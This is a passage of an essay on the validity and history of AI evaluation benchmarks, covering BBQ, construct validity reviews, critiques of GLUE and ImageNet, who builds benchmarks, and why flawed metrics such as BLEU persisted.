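BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, shows how a test can measure reasoning ability instead of bias. One question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't contain this information. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for their new commercial models.

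A shared format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Desai and colleagues caution that their labels are broad and that "bias" may cover several unrelated behaviours. If so, weak agreement doesn't prove that the tests are bad. Their results also don't separate reasoning or knowledge from a general ability that could raise scores on every capability test.

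Part of the trouble is that designers often don't define what they are testing. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences:

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Definition was contested (among those that gave one) | 47.8% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
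| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues also describe how borrowed questions can mislead. AIME, a mathematics contest, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on them won't predict how well it calculates with larger numbers.

The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But even if the percentages are far off, most benchmark papers still lack the statistics readers need to judge whether a lead is due to chance.

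Raji and colleagues made a more basic objection in 2021, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. The rooms are arbitrary, including one that holds only carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outdoors. Raji and colleagues argue that ImageNet and GLUE resemble this museum, because no finite collection of convenient tasks can represent vision or language in general. DARPA's contests had avoided the problem by testing practical jobs such as transcribing speech.

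Desai and colleagues' results partly support the use of general benchmarks. If tests of knowledge and reasoning rank models similarly, even an arbitrary mixture of them may be enough to show which model is stronger overall. That doesn't make the mixture a measure of "language understanding", and it wouldn't help a hospital decide whether a model can summarise its patients' records. Summarisation was the only capability in the study on which the rankings clearly differed from the others.

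### Who builds evaluations, and why

Benchmarks began as a way to choose which computer to buy. From 1962, a series called Standard EDP Reports compared computers on typical jobs, so that customers didn't have to weigh up every feature themselves. DARPA then used benchmarks to decide what research to fund. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how benchmarks went from there to being the main way of evaluating machine-learning models.

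Later builders had other motives. IBM's researchers wanted a cheap substitute for human judging. SuperGLUE and Humanity's Last Exam were meant to leave room above the best scores. METR and AISI want to find out, before anyone gets hurt, what models might do. OpenAI and Cognition build tests partly to guide their own products, and the results also help sell those products.

The effort of running tests explains much of what these groups have in common. In *Position*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers mostly test AI systems in isolation because studies with people require ethics approval, recruitment and much more time. They would keep benchmarks for basic screening, use models that imitate human partners to try out designs, and reserve trials with real people for systems close to release. They concede that the imitation users probably show too little fatigue, emotion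 and variety. This division is sensible as long as nobody treats the screening test as the final one, as developers did when they relied on saturated tests to assess dangerous abilities.

Money also affects what each group can build. Academics have often used existing material, as in GLUE, MMLU and SWE-bench. That was enough while models failed ordinary questions, but useful tasks took more expert time as models improved. Lambert (2026) observes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is expensive but much better understood than creating a meaningful test for the best models.

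The groups that can afford such tests usually have a conflict of interest or depend on someone who does. AI companies sell the models they rank, non-profits such as METR need those companies' permission to see internal records, and Chatbot Arena, which academics started, became a business. Knowing who built a test is therefore much less useful than being able to inspect it.

### Why some successors took years

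Researchers published criticisms of BLEU in 2003, but WMT's organisers were still telling people to stop using it in 2022. GLUE's successor, by contrast, was ready before any model had passed the human score.

The type of fault seems to explain much of this difference. When models score near the maximum on a test, anyone can see it on the leaderboard, and developers want a new test because they can no longer use the old one to show that their new model is better. A metric that no longer agrees with human judgement still gives different systems different scores, so researchers can report an improvement and reviewers can compare it with earlier work. Only a separate study reveals the problem, and few people have a reason to act on it.

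The field's faster pace today doesn't fully explain why some evaluations were replaced sooner than others, since researchers replaced GLUE in 2019, while nearly all translation papers were still reporting BLEU. Humanity's Last Exam is a recent example of a slow response. OpenAI was still reporting scores on it well after auditors had found many errors in its answer key. Models still got different scores on the exam, so developers could keep using it to compare them.

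A replacement also has to be technically feasible. The SuperGLUE team could assemble existing datasets, and LMSYS could correct for style by adding a few terms to a formula. COMET needed a strong multilingual language model and years of human ratings, neither of which was available when the first criticisms of BLEU appeared. That can't fully explain why BLEU stayed in use, since most papers also didn't use the many other metrics researchers had proposed.

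Finally, people have to care about the result. When scores on SWE-bench Verified stalled, OpenAI audited the benchmark because it and its competitors were using those scores to present new models. The Loebner Prize continued for 26 years after Shieber published his criticism, probably in part because hardly any researcher's funding or reputation depended on who won.
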